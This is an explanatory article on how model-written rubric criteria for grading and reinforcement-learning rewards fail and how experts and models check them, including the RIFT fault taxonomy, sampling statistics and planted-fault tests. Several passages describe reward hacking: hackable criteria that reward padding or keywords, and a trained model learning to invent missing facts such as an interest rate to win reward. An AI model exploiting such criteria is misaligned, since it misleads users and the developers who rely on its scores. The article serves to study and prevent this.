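# How model-written rubric criteria are checked before they are used for grading or reward

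## What model-written rubrics are and how their criteria fail

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to score the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Rubrics are most useful where there is no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, but it cannot check medical advice in the same way. A rubric replaces the vague question of whether the advice is good with more specific ones, such as whether it tells the patient when to see a doctor.

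Language models increasingly write the criteria too. This saves experts a great deal of work, but the criteria may be poor, so developers have to check them before using them.

### Roles and scoring

Scoring with a generated rubric involves three roles. The author model writes the rubric for a task. The model under evaluation writes a response to that task. The judge, also a language model, reads the response and decides which criteria it meets. Some papers call the judge a verifier or a grader. The same model can fill more than one role.

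Each criterion has a weight, and the score is the weight that a response earns divided by the most that it could have earned. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this for a rubric of k criteria as

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the response passes it and 0 if it fails. Dividing by the total puts long and short rubrics on the same scale, from 0 to 1. In their experiments an essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, for a total of 3.0. A response that fails one of the essential criteria and passes everything else earns 2.0, and its score is 0.67. Where a rubric also has negative weights for unwanted behaviour, the maximum is the sum of the positive weights alone.

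Models write the criteria instead of experts mostly because so many are needed. Gunjal and colleagues worked with about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which makes roughly 140,000 to 400,000 criteria per field. Few expert-written rubrics existed in either field, and commissioning them would have been expensive. A single generic list for every prompt would have been cheaper, but it did worse when they tried it, because generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires. So they had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write the rubrics, giving them a reference answer as a stand-in for expert knowledge.

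The score can serve as a grade or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and shifts towards those that earn higher rewards. In Gunjal and colleagues' set-up, the model being trained, the small Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a judge scored them using the rubric. The training algorithm then made the responses with above-average scores more likely. A bad criterion in a benchmark gives a wrong picture of a model, but in training it does more harm because the model learns to produce whatever the criterion mistakenly rewards.

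### An honest answer that loses

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares generated rubrics with expert-written ones, gives a small example of how this can happen. A user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The answer depends heavily on the rate. If the user means a single deposit with yearly compounding, 120,000 grows over thirty years to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%.

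The human annotators wrote three criteria for this question. A response should point out that key variables such as the interest rate are missing, avoid calculating a specific figure from guessed values, and ask the user for the missing information. The generated rubric instead scored the accuracy of the calculation, given whatever assumptions the response had made.

Suppose one response contains a request for the rate but no calculation, and another contains a figure calculated from an assumed rate of 3%. The first response wins under the human criteria because the second relies on an invented number. But the second passes under the generated criteria, while the first loses because it has no numerical result to check.

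The generated criterion checks the arithmetic, which would have been right if the user had stated a rate. The fault only shows when someone reads the criterion beside the question and notices that the rate is missing. A model trained on many rubrics of this kind would learn to make up missing facts.

### Nine ways for a rubric to fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts such faults into nine failure modes, called the RIFT taxonomy. Over four rounds, experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. A language model first grouped the criticisms, and the experts revised the groups until they found nothing new in further rubrics. In the table below, the example of rigidity comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Aich and colleagues.

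| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of praise has no definition | Ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has nothing to check against | "Totals are correct", for thirty invoices, with no list of the right totals |
| Non-atomic criteria | One item bundles several requirements | A single ten-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
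| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task demands | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line; the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling |
| Misalignment | The criterion has the wrong objective or a false assumption behind it | At least five academic citations in a haiku about winter |
| Rigidity | The criterion is narrower than the task | A particular code library for a database-query converter, though the user named none |
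| Redundancy | Several criteria score the same thing | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand" |
| Hackability | Padding earns full marks | Five points for ten pros and five for ten cons, relevant or not |
| Miscalibrated weights | Minor items outweigh the main one | Five points for a memo's filename, one for the right recommendation |

The rubric in the last example also gives five points for clear headings and five for reporting one figure, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 of the 16 points, or 94%.

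Some faults fit more than one row. The savings rubric is misaligned because it assumes that the question has a numerical answer, and it also lacks a criterion for asking about the rate. Misalignment and rigidity are also hard to distinguish, and Aich and colleagues' detailed decision rules treat them together.

Missing criteria deserve particular attention when the score is used as a reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that a response can violate a requirement the rubric omits without losing any reward. A partly specified criterion can have the same effect. In one of the paper's cases, a criterion asked for a definition of convergence but didn't specify precisely what the term meant, and a response that described the concept incorrectly still received full reward.

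Sources differ on criteria that depend on one another. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns against them because an agent then loses points several times for a single early mistake. Aich and colleagues do not count dependence alone as redundancy. They treat "the output is valid JSON" (a standard data format) and "the output has the required keys" as separate checks, even though broken JSON may well fail both. That seems right as a definition, but a rubric with no redundant criteria in this sense can still penalize one mistake several times.

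### Reliability and validity

The first three problems in the table (subjective, ungrounded and bundled criteria) damage reliability, the degree to which a criterion gives the same verdict when the same judge or a different one applies it again. For example, two careful judges can disagree about whether a summary is "sufficiently detailed" without either making a mistake. The other six problems damage validity, the degree to which a criterion measures what makes a response good for the task. Both terms come from educational testing.

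A criterion needs some reliability to be valid, because verdicts that flip at random cannot track quality. But a reliable criterion can still be invalid. In the savings example, ten judges would all agree on whether a response correctly calculated thirty years of growth at 3%, and the criterion would lead all ten to prefer the response with the invented rate.

The same gap appears in judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a judge's verdict stays the same when only the surface of a response changes, and whether it changes when the substance does. Judges that did well on the first measure averaged 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second. A good part of their consistency came from not responding to changes that should have altered their verdicts.

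Agreement is easy evidence to collect because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), points out that a rubric can have high agreement among human annotators and consistent judges while having no connection to the outcome it should predict. It cites a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Some parts of the rubric tracked the outcome closely, while others had almost no correlation with it and diluted the useful parts when all the scores were combined into one total.

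### Bad criteria and bad judging

A judge can also make mistakes when the criterion is sound. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 pairings of a response with a human-written criterion. They first removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check, about 6% of the original set, so the remaining errors were largely the judges' own. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on responses that truly pass and on those that truly fail. The highest judge score was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the much longer records of coding agents at work. Human annotators did about as well, at 94.5% and 90.5%.

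Peng and colleagues read through the strongest judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Sometimes a judge accepts partial satisfaction of a criterion as full satisfaction. In their example, the criterion is that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refuses to hand over a secret key but mentions the hidden rule while refusing, and the judge passes it because the key stayed secret. At other times a judge adds a requirement that the criterion does not contain, such as a specific wording.

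The distinction matters because the repairs are different. A bad criterion needs to be rewritten or deleted, but if the judge has misapplied a good criterion, the repair is a different judge or better instructions, and rewriting the criterion may only make it worse. The final score often doesn't show which of the two went wrong. In the savings case, the answer with the invented 3% could have won under a good rubric if a judge had misapplied the three human criteria. *PReMISE* (2026) treats one judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators, and most tests measure this combination of judge and rubric. Aich and colleagues raise the same problem with tests that look only at judges' agreement or at the performance of a trained model.

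Errors in the rubric and the judge can also cancel out. On the savings question, a judge that tends to add requirements might insist that a response ask for the missing interest rate, even though the rubric doesn't require it. The judge would then reach the right verdict, and the bad criterion would look sound until someone replaced the judge. To tell the two kinds of error apart, one has to change only the rubric or only the judge, for example by having people apply the same criteria by hand.

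### When a rubric is worse than none

Bad criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, using 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions in which the judge has to pick the better of two responses. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time with no rubric, but only 42.9% of the time when it first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone and then applied it. Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, fell from 57.4% to 41.5%.

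Both results are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties may explain part of this, since a rubric that gives both responses the same score picks no winner. Even so, the judge would have been more accurate without its own criteria. GPT-4o did much better, at 66.8%, when it could see sample responses while writing the rubric, so poor judging does not fully explain its low score. In the same condition, Llama did no better than it did without a rubric.

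GPT-4o was released in 2024 and has long since been overtaken, and the drop does not occur with every model. On the RubricBench pairs, seven models, most of them newer, all did somewhat better with their own rubrics than with none. But newer models still make the mistake in the savings example when they write rubrics. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had models write rubrics for tasks whose evidence could not support the answer requested. One task demanded the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the source documents contained no prevention trials and no such figure. One criterion in a rubric from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full credit for the answer "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance. A response that gave this number scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response explaining that the documents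 supported no number scored 36.

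## Expert review of sampled criteria

In expert review, someone who knows the field reads generated criteria alongside the task and judges them directly, without waiting to see what scores they produce. A clinician, for example, would probably have struck out the criterion that gave full credit for "0.0%". Because no expert can read hundreds of thousands of criteria, developers draw a sample and use it to estimate the quality of the rest.

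### What the reviewer sees and answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, describe such a review in unusual detail. They have three models propose criteria for a medical question and keep only those that all three support. To test whether this method helps, they took 17 questions and paired each with two lists of eight criteria, one from the full method and one from a single model. Two medical experts read all 272 criteria. They saw the question and the list, but no reference answer or responses, and were not told which method had produced the list. Neither expert saw the other's verdicts until both had finished.

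The experts answered four yes/no questions about each criterion:

- Would rewarding it be medically correct, safe and not misleading?
- Does it express a single requirement that a judge can assess on its own?
- Would meeting it materially improve the answer?
- Does it add something that the rest of the list doesn't already score?

The question about single requirements concerns reliability, and the others concern validity.

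Hiding who wrote a rubric helps prevent reviewers from judging it more harshly or kindly because a model wrote it. This is harder when the rubrics being compared look different. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed financial analysts a generated rubric and an expert rubric for the same question, labelled them alpha and beta, and randomly reassigned the labels each time. But the generated rubrics divided 100 points in steps of 0.1, while the expert ones used whole points. An analyst could learn to tell the two kinds apart, though this difference would not show which kind a model wrote.

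Some reviews ask experts to decide whether to keep each criterion rather than describe it. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn medical consultations, three experts each vote to keep or delete every candidate criterion and write down any changes they want. A criterion needs two votes to stay. The system then merges overlapping criteria and incorporates the written comments. This process produces a corrected list, whereas Zhu and colleagues' review estimates how often the models that write the criteria make mistakes.

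Reviews also differ in whether the expert sees any responses. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked machine-learning experts to rate criteria for research plans in the same study where the experts compared and graded two plans for each goal. These experts had real plans in front of them, while Zhu and colleagues' experts had to imagine what a response might look like.

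### Settling disagreements

Zhu and colleagues did not reconcile disagreements between experts and published each expert's pass rates separately. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had two raters score rubrics on a five-point scale. When the raters differed by a point or more, a senior adjudicator rescored both rubrics. If the raters gave whole numbers, every disagreement went to the adjudicator, so the final score in each disputed case is one person's opinion.

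A majority vote of three experts may catch only slightly more bad criteria than a single expert would. Suppose each expert independently overlooks 30% of the bad criteria. At least two of them will overlook about 22%, and the majority rule in *MedDialogRubrics* would keep those criteria. Requiring all three experts to approve each criterion would let through less than 3% of the bad ones. But if each expert also wrongly objects to 10% of the good criteria, this stricter rule would discard 27% of the good ones.

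Psychologists who design tests have a standard measure for panels like this. C. H. Lawshe proposed it in 1975 for employment tests, where a panel had to decide whether each item measured something essential to the job. The content validity ratio is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who call the item essential. It runs from −1, when nobody does, through 0, when half do, to 1, when everyone does. Suppose five financial advisers consider the criterion "asks the user for the interest rate" and four call it essential. The ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

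That is weak support, because five people voting by coin toss would reach a ratio of 0.6 or higher about 19% of the time, and 1 only 3% of the time. With so small a panel, only a unanimous vote is much evidence about a single criterion. If a vote to keep counts as "essential", a criterion can stay in *MedDialogRubrics* with a ratio of 0.33, and three people voting by coin toss would keep about half of the criteria. The ratio also measures only importance, so all five advisers might call a criterion essential even though its wording is too vague for a judge to apply.

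For a review as a whole, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree almost completely. Zhu and colleagues' experts gave the same verdict on medical validity for 99.3% of criteria, yet kappa was only 0.50. Their pass rates imply that each expert rejected two of the 272 criteria, with one rejection in common. When nearly everything passes, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, and kappa here depends on just the three criteria that at least one expert rejected. It therefore provides very little evidence of whether the experts could recognise an invalid criterion.

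### What reviewers found

Most generated criteria pass when experts judge them one at a time. In the medical review, both experts accepted 98.5% of the criteria from the single-model method and all of those from the three-model method as medically valid. They judged 86% to 87% of the single-model criteria clinically relevant, compared with 99.3% of the three-model criteria. But requiring three models to agree did not visibly improve the wording. The share of criteria with a single requirement was 83% to 86% for the three-model method and 88% to 89% for the single-model method, a difference that could be due to chance. About one in five of the three-model criteria still failed at least one of the four questions.

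Goel and colleagues found something similar with research plans. Models had extracted ten criteria for each research goal from a published paper. Twenty-five experts reviewed 100 goals, with three experts per goal, and gave the criteria an average of 4.3 out of 5. They rated 84% of the criteria 4 or higher, meaning at least necessary for a good plan. That rate is less impressive for a whole rubric than for a single criterion, because if the other 16% were spread randomly across rubrics, only about 17% of ten-item rubrics would consist entirely of necessary criteria.

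Reviewers who look for specific faults in whole rubrics find many more. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) published the first version of the failure taxonomy, which had eight modes instead of nine. Three experts labelled each of 85 rubrics, for 255 annotations in total. In a final round to test consistency, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. They agreed least, at 80%, on whether a rubric was misaligned or too rigid, because they had different thresholds for strictness. They agreed most, at 93%, on hackable rubrics and on "low signal" ones, which would give nearly the same score to responses of different quality. These differences may not mean much, because the published percentages are what a round of ten rubrics would produce. In a round that small, 80% agreement would mean the experts split two to one on three rubrics, and 93% would mean they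 did so on one.

The share of rubrics with each fault differed a good deal by author:

| Failure mode | Human-written rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic criteria | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded verification | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundancy | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | 21.1% | 40.0% |
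| Hackable | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Model-written criteria were vaguer and more tangled, while human-written criteria more often asked for the wrong thing or for too much. Authorship may not fully explain these differences, because the human-written and generated rubrics came from different datasets with different kinds of tasks. The groups also seem to have been small, since the percentages are consistent with 19 human-written rubrics and 30 generated ones.

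Qi and colleagues' 60% fault rate is a share of rubrics. Zhu and colleagues reported a share of individual criteria, with medical experts judging 88% of single-model criteria properly atomic. The two results are closer than they appear, because if 12% of criteria bundle several requirements, then 64% of eight-criterion rubrics will contain at least one that does.

It is less clear how much these labels matter for grading. Qi and colleagues found that judges disagreed with human preferences more often when rubrics had more failure labels, but the correlation was only 0.16. It may be this weak partly because a label records that a fault exists, but not how much the fault changes the score.

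Ratings of a whole rubric depend heavily on what the reviewer compares it with. Du and colleagues' raters scored rubrics for 240 pairs of a reasoning question and an answer. The generated rubrics averaged 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, against 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed nine-item checklist used for every question. The gain in relevance is unsurprising, since the generated criteria were written for the particular answer. The gain in coverage was much smaller, and a developer can't tell from these averages which criteria to delete.

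Lee and colleagues made a harder comparison, testing generated rubrics against ones written or reviewed by finance experts. In their system, a writer model researches each expected figure with web search and code, and a reviewer model made by another company reopens the sources and recalculates the values. Three analysts each considered 45 questions and chose the rubric they would rather grade with. Of the 135 choices, 107 went to the generated rubric and 21 to the expert one, with 7 ties. Each analyst clearly preferred the generated rubrics.

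The analysts agreed much less about particular rubrics. Pairs of analysts gave the same verdict 67% of the time, but the votes were so lopsided that they would have agreed about 66% of the time by chance, and kappa was 0.03. Their reasons conflicted too. One wanted points concentrated on the results that matter most, while another wanted credit for every step so that a grader can see where a calculation went wrong. The review therefore supports an overall preference for the generated rubrics but does not reliably identify which of them need repair. The analysts also worked in-house, so they may share the developers' idea of good grading.

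### How far a clean sample reaches

If experts read 100 randomly chosen criteria and find no defects, the sample rules out defect rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the true defect rate is p and defects are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of criteria read.

If 3% of criteria are defective, about 37% of 15-criterion rubrics would contain at least one defect (1 − 0.97¹⁵). Reducing that share to 5% would require a defect rate of about 0.34% per criterion. To show that the rate is that low, reviewers would have to find no defects in a sample of nearly 900 criteria.

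The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every defect. If they notice only 70%, the limit rises from 3% to about 4.3%, and the share of rubrics that may contain a defect rises from 37% to 48%.

Defects that cluster by task weaken the bound further. An author model that misreads a question is likely to write several bad criteria for it. In the savings example, the assumption that the question had a numerical answer affected the whole rubric. So 100 criteria from ten tasks tell a developer less than 100 criteria from a hundred tasks. Survey statisticians approximate the loss by dividing the sample size by

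1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of criteria per task and ρ is the correlation between defects within a task. With ten criteria per task and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 100 criteria are then worth about 36 independent ones, and the limit rises from 3% to about 8%. If the criteria for a task were always all good or all bad, only the ten tasks would count and the limit would be 26%.

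At a given defect rate, clustering concentrates the defects in fewer rubrics. At 3%, fewer than 37% of rubrics would be affected, but those rubrics would have more defects on average.

The medical review shows how wide the uncertainty can be. The experts found no medically invalid criterion among the 136 from the three-model method. Treating these criteria as independent gives an upper limit of about 2.2% on the rate of invalid criteria, but treating the 17 questions as the units gives 16%. Zhu and colleagues allow for clustering in their own comparisons by resampling whole questions to calculate confidence intervals. Their training set contains 49,046 criteria written for particular prompts, so even a rate of 2.2% would mean more than 1,000 invalid ones.

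Taking one criterion from each of many tasks is the simplest way to reduce clustering, but a reviewer can't detect redundancy or missing criteria by reading only one criterion from a rubric. Reading complete rubrics and counting each as one unit avoids both problems. If experts find no defects in 100 randomly chosen rubrics, at most about 3% of all rubrics are defective, at the same confidence level. However, the experts have to read perhaps 1,500 criteria.

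Lee and colleagues also reduce how much experts have to read, by reusing criteria. Models wrote a bank of 1,224 criteria for 200 kinds of financial task, and experts screened the bank once. Models then adapt these criteria to each new question, so experts have checked the general requirements but not the figures, dates and company details that the models add.

### What reading misses

An expert who judges a list item by item may never think about what the list leaves out. None of the four questions in the medical review covers omissions, and a vote to keep or delete can't add a criterion. This gap is most serious when the score is used as a reward. Qi and colleagues and Du and colleagues did ask reviewers to look for omissions. This is harder than judging the listed items, because reviewers have to work out what a good answer needs while the existing list is already influencing them. Writing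 down the main requirements before opening the rubric would help.

Reviewers also can't establish just by reading a criterion that it separates good responses from bad ones. The criterion "Advises the patient to see a doctor if symptoms persist" is sensible, but it is useless for ranking if every model gives that advice. Qi and colleagues' experts agreed well on which rubrics would have this problem, but they were making predictions, and the only way to check those predictions is to score actual responses.

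The text of a criterion also doesn't show how the judge will apply it. Zhu and colleagues describe a physics question with a criterion that required a radiation dose rate of 2.14 millirem per hour. One response gave that figure. Another did the same calculation but mistook the result for a rate per second, multiplied it by 3,600 and got 7,690. The judge passed both responses on all seven criteria. An expert reading the list would have had no reason to object to the dose-rate criterion.

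People and models can also interpret the same approved criterion differently. In Goel and colleagues' study, the experts tended to accept a criterion as satisfied if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. When a majority of experts marked a criterion as satisfied, three frontier models agreed in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The experts had rated most of these criteria as necessary, but the models in effect applied a more demanding version of them.

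Reviewers can't catch errors in facts they neither know nor look up. Three of the expert rubrics in the finance review contained factual errors. One stated that two of Intel's divisions had lost revenue in 2024, when both had grown. Another included general and administrative expenses in a measure of the restaurant chain Shake Shack's profit that excludes them. Two analysts identified all three errors, and both had used an AI assistant with web access to check figures, one on every question and the other on most. The third analyst didn't use the assistant, mentioned none of the errors, and preferred the faulty Shake Shack rubric because of its weighting. With only three analysts, the assistant may not explain the difference, but the case shows that an experienced professional can approve a rubric containing a wrong number. Reviews of factual criteria should therefore require experts to check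 the values against a source. Using models as the experts is a form of automated inspection and doesn't remove this need.

### Criteria that change when people see outputs

Even a careful expert may not know in advance which criteria to use. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied people who used a language model to help build automatic checks for model outputs, and found that participants revised their criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and compared it to teachers adjusting a rubric as they read more students' work, then having to regrade the earlier papers. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so a new model or a changed prompt could make a settled list out of date.

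An expert who approves criteria without seeing any responses may therefore change their mind after reading the first few. But showing responses also carries a risk. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria from domain experts and lay users before and after they read outputs, and also found changes. Some themes became less common after people saw outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. The study raises the possibility that participants were fitting their criteria to the examples instead of discovering what they wanted. For example, an expert who sees two responses with good citations and bad arithmetic may add a criterion about arithmetic and forget to ask for citations.

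Later work has mostly accepted drift and designed tools to allow for it. *iRULER* (Bai, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool in which users can revise a rubric while applying it, and a model gives feedback on both the text and the rubric. Six people used the complete loop on writing tasks they chose. This shows that people can refine a rubric in this way, but not that the later version measures quality better than the first.

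A more direct test would have experts write criteria before seeing any responses, revise them after seeing some, and then apply both versions to new responses from a different model. If scores from the revised list match independent expert judgments of the new responses more closely, the experts have learnt something general about the task. They have fitted the list to the examples if it does better only on the responses they had seen.

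## Automated inspection of the rubric's text

A model can read every criterion in a training set that contains hundreds of thousands of them, which is too many for a panel of experts. The check doesn't require sample responses, so a developer can run it as soon as the rubrics are written. However, it is hard to know whether the faults the model reports are real.

*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for mathematical and medical questions and includes such a check. Several models propose requirements and another merges them. An auditor model then checks whether the criteria are clear, relevant, assessable and free of overlap, and a refiner model revises the wording and weights. Experts still read samples. When they disagree with the judge, they decide whether the fault lies in the response, the judge's verdict, the rubric or the general list of professional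 requirements behind it. Models trained with these rubrics scored higher than their untrained versions on every benchmark reported, but the gain reflects the whole system, so it is little evidence of the auditor's own effect.

### Asking a model to name the faults

The most direct method is to give a model definitions of the failure modes and ask which ones a rubric has. Qi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 on 50 rubrics that people had labelled. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged rubrics that have the fault) and recall (the share of faulty rubrics that the model flags).

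F1 can be high for a common fault even if the model has no skill at detecting it. A program that flags every rubric has perfect recall, and its precision equals the frequency of the fault. The last column below shows the F1 such a program would get if each fault were as common as in the human-labelled rubrics described in the previous section.

| Failure mode | GPT-5.2's F1 | F1 from flagging every rubric |
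|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Low signal | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Non-atomic criteria | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Redundancy | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Ungrounded verification | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Hackable | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The model's best score, for subjective language, is therefore hardly better than it would get by flagging everything. It showed more skill at finding criteria that were redundant and those that were misaligned or too rigid. It correctly identified no hackable rubrics, though there were probably only about four to find.

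Different models also report very different faults. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models inspect the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. One model called 1.6% of the material hackable and another 41.9%. The share called low signal ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. Average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the failure mode. Kappa was 0.74 to 0.88 when models judged whether responses met the criteria, apparently because it is much easier to decide whether a response asks about allergies, for example, than whether a criterion is too rigid.

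Models can miss faults even when obvious wording signals them. In MentalHealthBench, another of the benchmarks that Dixit and Hosseini examined, about 12% of criteria contain a list introduced by "at least one of" or "all of the following". Two models flagged only about 6% of these as bundled. A text search would find them all, but someone would still have to decide whether each list was a mistake, since a doctor may well mean that any one of several warnings is enough. Splitting the lists into separate criteria changed models' average scores by at most a few points on this benchmark and on HealthBench Professional, and it didn't change their ranking.

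### Four kinds of measurement

In the October 2026 version of the taxonomy paper, Aich and colleagues replace the single question "what is wrong with this rubric?" with a set of measurements, mostly adapted from educational and psychological testing. Models supply the ratings, and formulas turn them into numbers.

Some measurements come from a simulated expert panel. A model reads the task, but not the rubric, and writes one-line descriptions of five experts suited to the task. For a review of how paramedics handled heart attacks, the panel consists of an emergency medical director, a paramedic who reviews cardiac cases, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. A model adopts each description while rating the criteria. The experts' votes on whether a criterion is essential determine its content validity ratio.

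Another family of checks maps the task's domain and labels the rubric's content as core, adjacent, general, background or irrelevant. For the paramedic review, the timing of the heart tracing would presumably be core, while general advice on clear writing would not. If a large share of the content is general or irrelevant, the rubric may be testing the wrong things.

The same simulated experts also rate how relevant each criterion is to the task's objectives. Their ratings give the average relevance, with and without weights, and counts of criteria that look good, bad or in need of review. A separate score measures redundancy.

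The remaining family concerns weights. Suppose a rubric for the savings question, in which the user gave no interest rate, has the following criteria:

| Criterion | Votes for "essential" | Content validity ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the interest rate is missing | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Asks the user for the rate | 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Explains compound interest | 2 of 5 | −0.2 | 3 |
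| Presents the answer in a table | 0 of 5 | −1.0 | 4 |

A rank correlation shows whether the essential criteria carry the most weight. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of criteria and d is the difference between a criterion's rank for essentialness and its rank for weight. Here the differences are −2, −2, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8, and the weights run almost directly against the panel's ranking.

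Aich and colleagues count a criterion as core if its content validity ratio is above zero. The two core criteria here have 3 of the 10 points, so the core weight share is 0.3. A response that doesn't mention the missing rate but passes everything else scores 80%. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, the correlation would be 1, the core weight share would be 0.7, and the same response would score 60%.

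How much of its score a response keeps after failing one core criterion depends heavily on the rubric's length. With 14 equally weighted criteria, a response that fails one keeps 93% of its score, however essential that criterion is. For the expert rubrics in the study, the average was 95.0%, even though core criteria held 83.5% of the weight. This doesn't show that the experts set the weights badly, but it does show why some rubrics use gates, which cap the score or reduce it to zero when a response fails a crucial requirement. The study's weight statistics don't cover gates.

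### Planting faults in expert rubrics

Aich and colleagues tested whether these measurements respond to real faults by deliberately damaging 60 expert rubrics. The rubrics came from GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. For most faults, a model rewrote selected criteria. For example, it made a criterion hackable by replacing the real requirement with something easy to fake, such as the presence of a keyword or heading. To test for missing criteria, a program deleted some from the rubric.

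They planted each of eight faults separately in about half of each rubric's criteria, for all 60 rubrics. For 15 of the rubrics, they also planted each fault in about a quarter and about three quarters of the criteria, which brought the total to 720 damaged variants. They then calculated 17 signals from the panel, the domain map and the relevance ratings.

A simple linear classifier trained on these signals correctly named the planted fault in 75.0% of cases on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A strong model asked directly to name the fault was correct in 56.7% of cases. Its worse problem was that it recognised sound rubrics as sound only 18% of the time. If 90 out of 100 rubrics were sound, it would raise a false alarm on about 74 of them.

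The signals changed most when criteria were hackable, rigid or misaligned. When half the criteria had one of these faults, average essentialness fell by 2.83, 2.04 and 1.85 standard deviations respectively. Ratings from a separate panel of two Claude models and one Gemini model showed drops of similar size, so the drops don't depend on GPT-5.5, which produced the main ratings. Ungrounded criteria changed each signal by at most 0.32 standard deviations, but the classifier still identified 78% of the rubrics with this fault by combining the signals.

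When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria into single pass-or-fail items, the rubrics got worse because a response could no longer earn credit for meeting only one of the two criteria. But weighted relevance rose by 1.5 standard deviations, and rose further as they merged more. A merged criterion covers more of the task, so a rater finds it more relevant. If a developer rewarded an author model for high average relevance, the model could learn to write a few broad criteria. Reporting the number of criteria beside the average would make this easier to notice.

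### What a user would not have

The 75.0% comes from comparing each damaged rubric with its own clean version, which a developer checking a new rubric doesn't have. Some of the strongest signals mean little without that comparison. For instance, deleting half the criteria shows up mainly as a drop of about seven in the number of criteria, but a developer who receives a rubric with seven criteria can't tell from the count that it should have had fourteen.

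The essentialness scores are more reliable. Aich and colleagues also compared damaged rubrics with clean ones without matching them by task. A hackable variant had a lower average score than a clean rubric 87% of the time, a rigid one 85% and a misaligned one 82%. These figures are encouraging, but half of the criteria in the damaged rubrics were faulty. At the rate they measured, making one criterion in 14 hackable would lower the average by only about 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and ordinary differences between rubrics could easily hide a drop of that size. A developer would probably learn more from low scores on individual criteria than from the average.

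Any cut-off would also have to vary by type of task. When half the criteria became too rigid, average essentialness fell by 0.87 on the GDPval rubrics but only 0.42 on the more technical Terminal-Bench ones.

The classifier also had an easier task than a developer does. A guessing rate of 12.5% implies that it chose among eight faults and could not answer that a rubric had none. Each variant contained only one planted fault, whereas a real rubric may be vague, redundant and incomplete at once. Merged criteria raise measured relevance and hackable ones lower it, so the two effects could partly cancel out in a rubric with both faults.

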